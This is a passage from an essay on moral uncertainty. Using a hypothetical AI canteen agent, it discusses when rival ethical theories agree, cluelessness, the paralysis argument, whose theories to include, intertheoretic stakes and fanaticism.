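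Counting all decisions equally can also mislead. If one of the 20 is a year's contract for fish, it may matter more than all the orders for salt and napkins together. Rival theories could therefore agree on 98 per cent of an agent's decisions and still disagree about most of what is morally at stake.

There is also selection in the other direction, because people seldom deliberate about options that every theory rejects, such as serving spoiled fish to save money. A count of the choices they debate therefore leaves out a lot of agreement. That agreement saves the manager no time, since nobody would have asked her about those options. The test is most useful for choices that look contentious but on which the theories agree, like Thursday's curry, and none of these studies includes a count of such choices.

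One reason to expect rival theories to agree about familiar cases is that philosophers test theories partly by asking whether their verdicts on clear cases are believable. They revise or abandon theories that permit gratuitous cruelty or breaking promises for trivial gains. The surviving theories tend to agree about such cases because philosophers have fitted them to the same judgements. Their agreement is therefore a good guide to what most people would accept, but weaker evidence of moral truth than agreement among theories developed independently. There is also less reason to expect them to agree about situations unlike the test cases.

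### When the reasons come apart

The climate survey can also illustrate how agreement ends. With a constant growth rate, the median philosopher's discount rate is 0.075 + 1.25*g* and the median economist's is 0.5 + *g*, both in per cent. The two are equal only when growth is 1.7 per cent a year. At other growth rates, the same moral views put different values on damage of £1,000 a century from now:

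| Annual growth | Philosopher's rate | Economist's rate | Value today to the philosopher | Value today to the economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% | £113 | £113 |
| 0% | 0.075% | 0.5% | £928 | £607 |
| −1% | −1.175% | −0.5% | £3,261 | £1,651 |

If future people are poorer than we are, the two components of the philosopher's view no longer cancel out, because both give future people more weight. One philosopher in the survey thought that severe climate change could turn growth negative and guessed that growth would be somewhere between plus and minus 2 per cent. Two governments that adopted the same climate policy for these two sets of reasons could favour very different policies after a long depression, even if neither had changed its moral views.

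They could also disagree about what to do next even if the facts stayed the same. Another philosopher in the survey recommended an η of 1.5 for most purposes but 0 for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change. On that view, the damage we do to our descendants counts just as much however rich they are. Someone who follows the ordinary formula might accept higher emissions now in return for leaving them richer, while someone who thinks of the damage as a wrong may refuse. The two could support the same carbon tax this year and disagree about the compensation scheme next year.

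The canteen agent can guard against some of this by recording how narrow each agreement is. Suppose Thursday's curry scores 12 on both views, while the fish keeps its scores of 10 and −90. The humans-only view then favours the curry by 2 points and the all-suffering view by 102. If the cook changes the curry recipe and the diners' enjoyment of it falls by 3 points, the humans-only view will favour the fish by 1 point, while the all-suffering view will still favour the curry by 99. The agreement depends on the 2-point margin, so the agent should run the test again whenever something happens that could eliminate it.

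Even with a margin, the theories may disagree when the agent faces a new question. If the curry sells out and the supplier asks what to send instead, the agent may be tempted to reply that anything equally popular will do, and the supplier may well send fish. Popularity was the only reason to choose the curry on the humans-only view, but it was just part of the reason on the other view.

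## Is almost every consequential action philosophically loaded?

A sceptic about the disagreement test could question even the canteen agent's purchases of salt and napkins, which seemed safe for it to make alone. The napkins came from felled trees that animals had lived in. The ship that carried the salt burned fuel, which will warm the climate for people not yet born. The cheapest brand may come from the factory with the worst accident record. Whatever the agent buys, some plausible theory may imply that it should buy a different product, and then the test requires it to ask the manager.

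The worry arises because the agent's verdict table must include every detail of an action that matters under any theory on the list. As an invented example, suppose a purchase has 20 such details, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of making some theory reject it. The chance that no theory rejects the purchase is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Out of 1,000 purchases a month, the agent would report about 880 to the manager. At three minutes each, they would take her 44 hours, more than a working week.

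### What is contested in ordinary tasks

Canteens buy animals, so they are an easy target. But other office work also contains details over which moral theories part.

| Task | Contested detail | How the theories part |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | A two-year gap spent caring for a parent | A view on which the best-qualified person deserves the job counts the lost experience against her. A prioritarian gives her interests extra weight if the caring left her worse off. |
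| Ranking job applicants | Statistics suggesting that people like her soon resign | A utilitarian counts the likely cost of replacing her. A view based on individual rights may forbid judging her by other people's behaviour. |
| Booking a flight | A dearer direct flight with lower emissions | A view that gives future people full weight has a reason to pay more. A view that limits duties to people alive now has a weaker one. |
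| Booking a flight | A cheap ticket with a tight connection | Expected value may favour the saving. A risk-averse theory gives extra weight to a missed connection. |
| Summarising a medical record | An old suicide attempt, in a summary for a physiotherapist | A utilitarian includes it if that would improve care overall. An ethics of duties may treat it as something the patient told a psychiatrist in confidence. |

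Writing a summary is mostly deciding which facts to include, so the agent can't avoid these questions by sticking to the facts.

However, a detail can matter under a theory without changing which action the theory recommends. Suppose the direct flight costs $80 more and saves a tenth of a ton of carbon dioxide. Under the philosophers' median values in the climate survey, a ton does $219 of damage, so the saving is worth about $22. Someone who gives future people that much weight would still book the cheaper flight, and would switch only if the damage exceeded $800 a ton. But someone who thinks that emitting carbon wrongs future people might refuse to weigh the damage against the fare, and then the theories could disagree about which flight to book.

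"Loaded" can therefore mean that an action is morally relevant under some theory, or that some theory would favour a different action. Nearly everything an agent does is loaded in the first, weaker sense, but only the second matters to the test. The 10 per cent in the napkin calculation was a guess at the share of actions loaded in the second sense, and the real figure depends on how close the options are.

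This reply assumes that the agent can see most of what matters. Two well-known arguments start from the claim that it can't.

### Cluelessness

*The Cluelessness Objection* describes a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler. James Lenman argued in 2000 that ordinary actions regularly have hidden consequences on this scale, so consequentialists have almost no idea which actions are right. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) apply his argument to Hitler himself. Starting the Holocaust changed which people were later born, so a consequentialist can hardly tell whether its effects over all of history make it wrong. But we can tell that it was wrong, and Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

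In *Cluelessness*, Greaves explains how a trivial act could have such effects. If you help an old lady across the road, you change the timing of both your journeys, and you delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day. A change of a few seconds is very likely to alter which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Your act is then a partial cause of everything that child does, including the child's effect on who is born in the next generation.

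On this account, such effects spread over time, whereas the philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that they fade like ripples on a pond. The effects are also unlikely to cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go up or down and the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 independent effects of equal size, the average imbalance is about 80 times the size of one effect, which could easily be larger than the good you did at the roadside.

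Greaves accepts that we can't know which of two acts will turn out better, but argues that we can still be guided by their expected value. Helping the old lady might lead to an extra dictator in the twenty-second century, but for every story like this, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her has the same result. If we give both stories equal credence, they cancel out, and the difference in expected value depends only on the visible benefit of helping.

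Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, on which you should give two possibilities equal credence if you have no more evidence for one than for the other. The unrestricted principle contradicts itself. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf. Under the principle, your credence that the book is red should be 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if you list every colour. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, even if nobody has stated it exactly. We rely on one when we treat heads and tails as equally likely, and so do medical researchers when they draw conclusions from a trial.

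*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply that borrows the title of Lenman's paper, adds that the reason to save a life is as strong as the value of that life, however large the unknown effects. It also disagrees with Lenman's advice to treat invisible consequences as morally irrelevant. If opening a box would either cause or prevent a future holocaust and you could not tell which, it argues, you should badly want to know, even though you would have no reason to open the box or leave it shut. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that the cluelessness objection should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about our knowledge troubles people who believe in a real world.

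For the canteen agent, Greaves's reply means that the invisible effects add the same expected amount to every row of a column. They can't change a theory's ranking, so they can't create a disagreement.

### When the evidence points both ways

Greaves thinks a different kind of ignorance is harder to dismiss. In what she calls complex cluelessness, you have some reason to think one act will have better long-run effects, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her main example is a donation for bed nets. Saving children affects population size, both because they may have children and because parents respond to lower child mortality. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and because these arguments are of different kinds, they don't cancel out as the two stories about the dictator do.

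The canteen has a version of this problem. A cod left in the sea eats smaller fish, whose suffering also counts on the all-suffering view. Suppose the agent considers this and can no longer give the fish dish a score of −90 on that view. All it can say is that the score lies between −90 and 20, depending on which reasonable estimates it uses. The plants still score 5. Greaves discusses three rules for such cases, and they have very different effects on the disagreement test:

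- A liberal rule permits an option unless some alternative beats it on every reasonable estimate. It permits both dishes on the all-suffering view, so the fish passes the test and the agent orders it.
- A restrictive rule permits an option only if no alternative beats it on any reasonable estimate. It permits neither dish, so the agent can never pass the test.
- On a third rule, it is indeterminate whether either dish is permissible, and the cell in the table has no settled verdict.

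Greaves finds the third rule the most promising account of why such choices feel uncomfortable. The liberal rule has a perverse result for an agent that has to decide when to ask, because the less the agent knows about the consequences, the fewer conflicts it finds. Recording the verdict as unsettled is more honest. But that does not mean the agent should interrupt the manager, who is unlikely to know more about the diet of cod. It could ask a marine biologist, or ask the manager only because she decides the menu.

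Greaves also doubts how much this kind of cluelessness should worry us. People face the same conflict of reasons when they choose a degree or a job, or wonder whether to give up caffeine. Most of them use their judgement and carry on, and she thinks that being paralysed by every such choice would be something like an illness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, however, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also says that the reply about equal credences may not help much if evidence is seldom truly balanced.

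### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) contend in *The Paralysis Argument* that many non-consequentialists can't ignore the unknown harms and benefits even when they are balanced. Most non-consequentialists think the reasons against causing harm are stronger than both the reasons against allowing it and the reasons to provide a benefit of the same size.

MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of enchanted dice in a box. If you shake the box, you gain a dollar, but a low roll will save someone's life and a high roll will kill someone. On the usual non-consequentialist view, you should leave the box alone, because a chance of saving one person does not make up for a chance of killing another. But driving to the supermarket is much like shaking the box. By altering the traffic, you alter who is born, and some of those people will cause fatal accidents while others prevent them.

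Suppose, for illustration, that a death you cause counts ten times as much as one you allow or prevent, and that the trip will eventually cause 100 deaths and avert 100. Its long-run effects then score −1,000 + 100 = −900. If you stay at home, you should expect just as many deaths and rescues to follow, but you will only have allowed them, so they score −100 + 100 = 0. The benefit of getting milk is too small to make up the difference. The same reasoning applies to almost anything else you might do, which implies that you should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and treat it as a reason to doubt the principles behind it.

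The sum would balance if a life you save also counted ten times as much as one you let someone else save. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this weighting with a case about a single vial of medicine. You can use it to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five people you can't reach. You should obviously let the five be saved, but the weighting would give your own rescue a score of 10 and the other rescue a score of 5.

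They consider several other ways out:

- One could ignore effects that are too improbable to foresee. But if a probability is low enough to ignore when one life is at risk, a fixed cut-off would also let you ignore it when a million lives are at risk.
- One could say that you do not cause harm that comes about through other people's free choices. But you should not sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even if a competitor will supply them when you refuse.
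- One could deny that such a tangled chain of causes counts as doing harm. But if you press a button on a magician's box containing millions of unknown mechanisms, and you know that someone in the front row will die as a result, you have killed her.
- One could permit any action that leaves nobody worse off in expectation. But suppose a town can buy an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a greater number of passengers. Everyone in the town may have a better chance of survival with it, yet MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong to run such a service.

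Unruh (2023) defends a view related to the last reply in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. On this view, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it when an action raises nobody's risk of harm in advance. As far as anyone can tell, a trip to the supermarket raises no particular person's risk through its distant effects, so the reason against doing harm gets no extra weight. The ambulance is harder to classify, because it raises a pedestrian's risk of being run over while lowering her overall risk of death.

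*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) considers another reply, which it credits to David O'Brien. Under the doctrine of double effect, the strict rules apply to harms that people intend or use as a means, and shoppers neither intend nor use accidents that happen a century later. But the doctrine alone permits too much. If you are racing to save five people from drowning and have to drive over someone on the path, that death is also a side effect, yet most non-consequentialists think you must stop. The post suggests that people object to this death and ignore the distant ones mainly because they can picture the victim, which is a poor basis for a moral principle.

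MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred way out is to act for the sake of the long-term future. Work to prevent a catastrophic pandemic, for example, has expected long-run benefits large enough to outweigh the long-run harms. But this permits only actions that serve that goal, so it makes morality extremely demanding. They point out that many consequentialists already accept a similar demand because so many people could live in the future. If they are right, consequentialists and non-consequentialists agree far more than they seem to, but on a view that would rarely permit ordinary work such as running a canteen.

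The paralysis argument does not show that the canteen agent must keep asking its manager, because a theory that condemns nearly every action condemns asking too. Both the fish and the plants arrive in a van that disturbs the traffic, so a theory with this problem subtracts the same expected amount from both. Asking the manager also incurs a penalty, because the conversation changes when she goes home and whom she meets on the way. Only ordering nothing might escape it.

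### Limiting the number of questions

The sceptic's remaining worry is the long list of foreseeable effects, most of them small. A designer could tell the agent to ask only when the loss from a mistake would exceed some minimum on at least one theory. This would prevent most questions about small matters like the napkins, provided the theories share a scale on which to set the minimum. But it would also let through small wrongs that add up. If the minimum is 100 points, the agent never asks the manager about the Wednesday fish, which risks a loss of 95 points each week and 4,940 over a year.

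The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the same problem with rules that permit any action whose risk of violating a moral constraint is low enough. In a case from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, two skiers are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. You may kill a skier who is doing this deliberately, but not one who is innocent. If the acceptable risk of killing an innocent skier is 10 per cent, and each skier has a 6 per cent chance of being innocent, you may shoot each of them separately. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6 per cent, so you may not shoot both with a single bullet.

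Some philosophers reply that the limit should apply to the risk each person faces. Michael Huemer objects that this favours spreading risks just below the limit over many people. An agent that screens 10,000 job applicants, with a 0.9 per cent chance of treating each one unjustly, would satisfy a 1 per cent limit but still wrong 90 people on average.

A minimum credence would exclude far-fetched theories, but it could also exclude unlikely theories with high stakes. If an agent ignored every view in which it had less than 5 per cent credence, it would not have to consider whether salt has feelings. Under the same rule, the foundation leader with 1 per cent credence that hens matter would have ignored a question worth up to $3.7 million to her. The rule's effect also depends on how the agent divides up the views. If 12 per cent credence in the moral importance of fish is split equally among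 three versions of the view, each has 4 per cent and the agent ignores all three, even though they recommend the same meal. Adding up the credence behind each recommended action before applying the minimum would prevent this. It would not help the leader, who needs a rule that takes account of the stakes as well as the credence.

A third possibility is to stop worrying about mistakes that people can correct. Carlsmith says that "life goes on" after everyday philosophical mistakes, even about questions as serious as whether a fetus is a person. He accepts that such mistakes can be very harmful, and he expects AIs to make them too. He considers a mistake an existential threat when it puts humanity on the wrong path more permanently, because a wrong answer becomes fixed or goes uncorrected for too long.

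His exception is about the fate of civilisation, but a designer could apply the same idea to small tasks by letting the agent act alone whenever someone can undo the result. The agent would then need to ask fewer questions before buying a refundable ticket than a non-refundable one. But theories can disagree about what counts as undoing something. On the humans-only view, next week's menu can make up for a poor lunch, but on the all-suffering view, the fish have already suffered. An employer can reopen a shortlist, but by then the rejected applicant may have taken a worse job. To be safe, the agent should treat an action as reversible only if the reversal would repair the harm according to every theory on its list. Somebody also has to notice the mistake, since a patient who never learns that a summary left something out can't ask for a correction.

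Finally, the agent can ask about a policy instead of a single case. If the 880 loaded purchases raise only 15 different questions, the manager could spend half an hour on each question and finish in seven and a half hours, and she would not have to repeat the work next month. She could also consider a year's fish purchases together and notice harms that are too small to meet the minimum stake in any single purchase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that the long-term effects of using a procedure repeatedly may sometimes be easier to predict than those of a single act, though it adds that the size of this advantage is hard to judge.

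The manager's approval may cover cases she did not have in mind. If she approves "popular seafood" while thinking of cod, the agent may later order octopus, which she might have judged differently. She can reduce this risk by giving her reason and asking to see the first purchase of any new kind.

The moral verdict can also depend on whether we judge a policy or a single case, as the ambulance example shows. Suppose a clinic lets its agent leave notes more than ten years old out of its summaries. Shorter summaries might improve every patient's prospects by helping doctors spot what matters, but then the agent omits a record of an old allergy that would have saved someone's life. A theory based on each patient's prospects in advance can permit the rule, while a theory that limits harming one patient to benefit others may not. If the agent asks only whether the clinic wants shorter summaries,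 it will get an answer without anyone having considered that patient.

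## Who chooses the theories, and what does the choice cost?

On Thursday the canteen agent ordered the curry because both views on its list favoured it. Under a third view the curry might have been objectionable, and the agent would then have had to consider asking the manager. Philosophers considering almost the same meal have overlooked objections of this kind.

Several philosophers have discussed an argument that moral uncertainty gives people a strong reason to avoid meat. MacAskill and colleagues present it through Harry, who thinks that animals probably don't matter morally but isn't sure. If animals do matter, eating meat is gravely wrong, whereas if they don't, choosing a vegetarian dinner only makes his evening a little less enjoyable. Dan Moller wrote that "avoiding meat doesn't seem to be forbidden by any view", and Weatherson that people rarely have moral doubts about eating tofu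 curry. Ted Lockhart said of a parallel argument about abortion that, if it is sound, people can make the decision without much of what philosophers have written on the subject.

Moller and Weatherson considered only moral objections. Harry's enjoyment gives him a reason to eat the meat if animals don't matter, but neither view on his list implies that the vegetarian dinner would be wrong.

### Adding theories to Harry's list

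MacAskill and colleagues add the total view in population ethics, according to which it is good to create a new individual if its life will be good enough. Someone who buys meat increases demand, so farmers raise more animals and later kill them, though the buyer does not kill any himself. Cows, sheep and humanely raised chickens and pigs appear to have moderately happy lives, so on the total view it may be wrong not to buy their meat.

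| | Animals matter (non-consequentialist view) | Animals matter (total view) | Animals don't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | Seriously wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Vegetarian dinner | Permissible | Seriously wrong | Small cost to Harry |

Each dinner is now seriously wrong on some view. If Harry finds the total view very plausible, beef or lamb may have the higher expected choiceworthiness. If he finds it implausible and thinks people should not be complicit in wrongdoing, the vegetarian dinner may still be better.

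Harry could retreat to a narrower rule against eating factory-farmed chickens, whose lives seem bad. MacAskill and colleagues think this is basically right on almost any reasonable view. But they point out that the rule still depends on a moral judgement about which lives are worth living, and that it is not wholly unreasonable to think even these chickens have lives worth living.

Their second addition is a strong duty to give to the poor. Peter Singer has argued that failing to donate is as wrong as letting a child drown in front of you. A strict vegetarian has to turn down some cheap meals, which leaves him less money to donate. MacAskill and colleagues use an estimate that donating $3,200 does as much good as saving a life. A diet that costs an extra $1.53 a week adds up to that much over forty years. Harry therefore has a third option, which is to eat whatever is cheapest and donate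 the difference.

| | Animals matter, duty to donate | Animals matter, no duty | Animals don't matter, duty to donate | Animals don't matter, no duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | Seriously wrong | Seriously wrong | Seriously wrong | Permissible |
| Vegetarian dinner | Slightly wrong | Permissible | Seriously wrong | Small cost to Harry |
| Cheapest dinner, donating the savings | Permissible | Moderately wrong | Permissible | Small cost to Harry |

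Again, every option is wrong on some view. This table also leaves out the total view, so a fuller table would need more columns.

The original list covered the obvious positions on whether animals matter, but it left out theories about population and charity, which people wouldn't think to consult when deciding what to eat. Theories about other subjects also bear on abortion, because having a child affects the environment, uses money that could help others and, on some views of population, may be wrong even if the child will be fairly happy. So an agent that lists only the theories about the question in front of it can miss disagreements that come from theories about other questions.

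### How much is at stake

Even with a fixed list of theories, somebody has to decide how their stakes compare. Philosophers call this an intertheoretic comparison. MacAskill and colleagues show how much this comparison matters with a deliberately simple example, in which ordinary morality counts a unit of human welfare 10,000 times as much as a unit of animal welfare. A rival view counts them equally, which could mean raising animal welfare to the value ordinary morality gives human welfare, or lowering human welfare to the value ordinary morality gives animal welfare.

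Suppose eating chicken gives Harry 0.01 units of welfare and takes one unit from the chicken, while a vegetarian meal gives him 0.001 units and harms no animal. If ordinary morality gives Harry's welfare 10,000 times the weight of the chicken's, the chicken meal scores 0.01 × 10,000 − 1 = 99.

| | Ordinary morality | Equal, with animals raised | Equal, with humans lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of human welfare | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
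| One unit of animal welfare | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Eat chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Eat vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

Both versions of equality favour the vegetarian meal, so the disagreement test gives the same result with either. But the version determines which choice risks more. If equality raises the value of animals, Harry risks losing 9,910 points by eating chicken and only 89 by avoiding it, so he should avoid it if his credence in equality exceeds 0.9 per cent. If equality lowers the value of humans, he risks less than one point by eating chicken, so he should avoid it only if his credence exceeds 98.9 per cent.

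The comparison also affects whether an agent should ask anyone. If the agent has 0.25 credence in equality, a perfect answer is worth 0.75 × 89, or about 67 points, under the first version and 0.25 × 0.991, or about a quarter of a point, under the second. If interrupting the manager subtracts one point, the agent should ask her only under the first version.

Two theories could agree about every choice and still differ about how much matters. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of utilitarianism, one in which nobody has any rights and one in which people have rights not to be killed and equally strong rights to be saved. Both versions recommend the same actions, but only the second gives people the dignity that some critics say comes from having rights. An agent that knows only what a theory recommends cannot tell which version it has.

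Suppose Harry has 50 per cent credence in ordinary morality, 49.5 per cent in the version of equality that lowers humans and 0.5 per cent in the version that raises animals. That 0.5 per cent is enough to make the vegetarian meal the better choice. MacAskill and colleagues find it somewhat plausible that the high-stakes version should usually prevail, but they worry about letting it do so when the credence in it is very small.

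Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, proposes that comparisons should depend on the content of the theories, including the reasons behind their verdicts. A designer could then defend one version of equality over the other by asking why its supporters think animals are equal, though the choice still wouldn't be morally neutral.

### Short lists and long lists

Harry's first list was too short, so it showed an agreement that did not exist. A list can also be too long. Under the disagreement test, every theory on the list has a veto, so adding a theory can end an agreement but can never create one. As an invented example, suppose that each theory independently rejects 5 per cent of the canteen agent's usual purchases. The share that *n* theories all accept is then 0.95ⁿ:

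| Theories on the list | Purchases that all of them accept | Purchases in dispute, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 226 |
| 10 | 60% | 401 |
| 20 | 36% | 642 |

Real theories are not independent. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism are both based on welfare, so they tend to reject the same purchases. Some purchases are more divisive than others. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 purchases are hard cases, and that each theory rejects half of those and none of the rest. Each theory still rejects 5 per cent overall, but five theories would all accept about 903 purchases, and twenty would all accept about 900. The extra fifteen theories add little to the manager's work, because at least one of the first five already rejects nearly everything they reject.

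If twenty theories each ruled out a different 5 per cent of purchases, none would pass. Adding a theory very similar to the others raises few new questions but also reveals little that they miss. An unfamiliar theory may reveal a serious wrong, but it may also take up a lot of the manager's time.

The manager will notice if the list is too long, because the agent will keep interrupting her with questions, but she may never notice if it is too short, because she won't see the questions a longer list would have led to. If she shortens the list whenever the questions annoy her and nothing prompts her to lengthen it, the agent will gradually stop finding disagreements.

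### Rules for inclusion

Instead of choosing theories one by one, a designer could adopt a rule, such as including every theory in which the agent has some credence. Taken literally, this rule would include almost any theory. Tarsney is sympathetic to the principle that people should have some credence in every moral claim that is not a logical falsehood, even the claim that torturing babies for fun is obligatory. He adds that such a credence may be too close to zero to be worth considering in practice. The rule therefore needs a cut-off.

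The rule must also specify whose credences count. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether to use the credences a decision-maker actually has or the ones she ought to have. If the rule uses actual credences, a dogmatic agent will have a short list of theories and seldom ask for help, although it may need help more than a doubtful agent does. Tarsney cites evidence that when people give a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the right answer, they are wrong far more than 10 per cent of the time, and he suspects that they are overconfident about morality too. If the rule uses the credences the agent ought to have, somebody has to say what it ought to believe about ethics. Either way, the rule favours the views of whoever trained the agent or set its credences.

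Support among philosophers is easier to check. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which respondents could endorse more than one theory. Thirty-seven per cent supported virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do, while 32 per cent supported deontology and 31 per cent supported consequentialism. All three would pass any reasonable cut-off, but they are too broad to give the definite verdicts needed to fill in a column. For example, 48 per cent of respondents favoured eating meat in ordinary circumstances and about 45 per cent favoured a vegetarian or vegan diet, and a consequentialist could be on either side.

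About a third of the respondents leaned towards particularism, the view that general principles can't capture what is right and wrong. A particularist has no theory an agent could derive verdicts from, so a list of theories may leave out her view.

The rule assumes that philosophers have moral expertise, or at least deserve a special say. But Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends towards the truth, so they don't claim that their survey results are a guide to it. They invited 7,685 philosophers, all from departments in English-speaking countries or with publications in English, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey. Of these, 1,004 worked in the United States and 1,430 identified with the analytic tradition, which is dominant in English-speaking departments. The survey had no questions from non-Western traditions, because Bourget and Chalmers could not find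 any that were familiar enough to respondents and suited multiple choice. The rule can also exclude minority views within the profession. Thirteen per cent said that first-trimester abortion is impermissible in ordinary circumstances, so a 15 per cent cut-off would remove that view from a medical agent's list, and some of the agent's patients would object.

A third rule is to include the views with enough support in the population. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this only moves the moral decision earlier, to when the designer decides who belongs to the population. About a quarter of humanity is under 15. Neither fish nor future people, who may vastly outnumber everyone alive, can answer a survey. If the canteen agent polls the diners about whether fish matter, it has already decided that only the diners' opinions count.

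Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. They benefit from a quicker journey, but the pollution also affects people who had no say. One study he cites found that programming alone can change such a car's energy use per mile by 13 per cent. The designer can't leave the AI to decide whose views count, because any procedure for deciding that needs an initial set of people. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with a vote among men.

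A population rule also gives people an incentive to change the population or its opinions. In the canteen, a fish supplier could try to change opinions by advertising. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people might even try to change the population through fertility policy or genocide.

The last rule is to include something from each major moral tradition. Designers have reason to consider it, because Western ethical values dominate the design of artificial moral agents, according to a review by Zoshak and Dew cited in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025). Breadth would help people whose views the philosophers' survey barely covered. Religious codes, for example, differ about duties to ancestors and about intoxicants, so using wine in the canteen's sauce would become a moral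 question.

However, this rule includes a tradition regardless of how many followers it has or how plausible its claims are. It also requires someone to decide where one tradition ends and another begins, and who speaks for each. If the canteen agent takes its Buddhist verdicts from one school's monks, it leaves out the views of Buddhists who disagree with them.

A designer might include every theory that passes any of the four rules. That would protect against omissions but make the list longer and raise more questions. Requiring a theory to pass all four would save the manager's time but exclude most minority views. The choice depends on how bad it is to miss a moral objection compared with wasting the manager's time.

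### Variants and missing theories

The number of entries a theory gets on the list may also affect the decision. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who has 40 per cent credence in a non-consequentialist theory and 60 per cent in utilitarianism. Only utilitarianism permits killing one person to save ten. If she follows the theory she finds most credible, she kills. Then she learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different forms and gives each 30 per cent. The non-consequentialist theory is now her most credible, so she refrains, even though both forms of utilitarianism still permit the killing.

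Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend following the most credible theory, propose counting two theories as one only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of Tracy, who is 98 per cent confident in prioritarianism but unsure exactly how much extra weight the worse-off should get. She gives 1 per cent credence to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism and 2 per cent to utilitarianism. The versions differ only in rare cases, but the proposal counts them as separate theories, so utilitarianism is her most credible theory and she has to follow it.

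Adding a copy of a theory doesn't change the result of the disagreement test, because the copy forbids only what the original already forbids. It doesn't change a weighted sum either, if the variants divide the original theory's credence among them and score the options alike. But a designer who gives every entry equal weight can change the result by splitting a theory into several entries. Consequentialism has a third of the weight if it is listed once alongside deontology and virtue ethics, but two-thirds if the designer lists four versions of it.

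A list of moral theories can include only those that someone has already thought of. Tarsney observes that the number of moral theories with active supporters is still growing, and that people in many times and places accepted slavery, arranged marriage and leaving unwanted infants to die. He infers that our descendants will probably find many of our moral beliefs absurd, including some that even the most thoughtful people today would not suspect. A merchant who consulted only the respected opinions in a slave-owning town might have found no disagreement about buying sugar from a plantation.

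An agent could reserve some credence for an unknown theory, but it doesn't know how that theory would judge the options. If it gives every option the same score under that theory, the ranking stays the same. The reserved credence can still give the agent a reason to prefer choices that people can reverse, since they may later discover what was wrong. It is also a reason to ask the manager open questions, so that she can say if every theory on the list has overlooked what matters.

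### Fanaticism

Admitting more theories makes it more likely that one of them will imply enormous stakes. Such a theory can determine the choice even when the agent has very little credence in it, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, under which he should lie, and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory under which no consequences could justify lying. If the lie is infinitely bad under absolutism, its expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity, even if his credence in absolutism is only one in a billion.

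*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with finite stakes. A firefighting robot in a smoke-filled hallway has time for only one room. It can see a collapsed person in the room on the right. The door on the left is closed, and there is a 50 per cent chance that four residents are behind it. Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people, while the robot's duty-based theory favours the person in visible danger.

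| | Utilitarian (0.99) | Duty-based (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right. The utilitarian stake is 1 and the duty-based stake is 9,000, so the duty-based theory determines the choice whenever the credence in it exceeds 1 in 9,001.

One response is to have no credence in such theories. MacAskill and colleagues object that this would mean being so certain that no evidence could ever change your mind, and serious philosophers have defended absolutist views. Another response is to accept that Doug must not lie. But he should also have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Both options could then be infinitely wrong, so the calculation can't recommend either. For the same reason, it can't give a value for asking someone.

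They point out that infinite stakes cause the same trouble for factual uncertainty, as when someone gives a small credence to an infinitely good heaven, and that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. They also suggest two remedies specific to moral uncertainty. An absolutist theory might only rank options, and then Doug can use the Borda rule, which prevents any theory from overwhelming the rest. Or a lie might be equally bad on both theories, while a life matters infinitely more on the utilitarian theory than on the absolutist one. They calculate that Doug should then lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. They admit that this way of comparing the theories seems less natural than the first comparison.

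Szabo and colleagues change the rule for combining scores instead. One of their proposals ranks options by their weighted median, the score with half of the credence on either side. The left room's median is −1 and the right room's is −2, so the robot goes left. They prove that this rule is never fanatical by their definition. But in the canteen it would choose the fish, with a median of 10, over the plants, with a median of 5, even if the all-suffering view scored the fish at −90,000 instead of −90. This is too insensitive for anyone who thinks a one-in-four chance of a serious wrong should count for something. Their other proposal, a trimmed mean, leaves out the most extreme scores before averaging, so the designer has to decide how much to trim.

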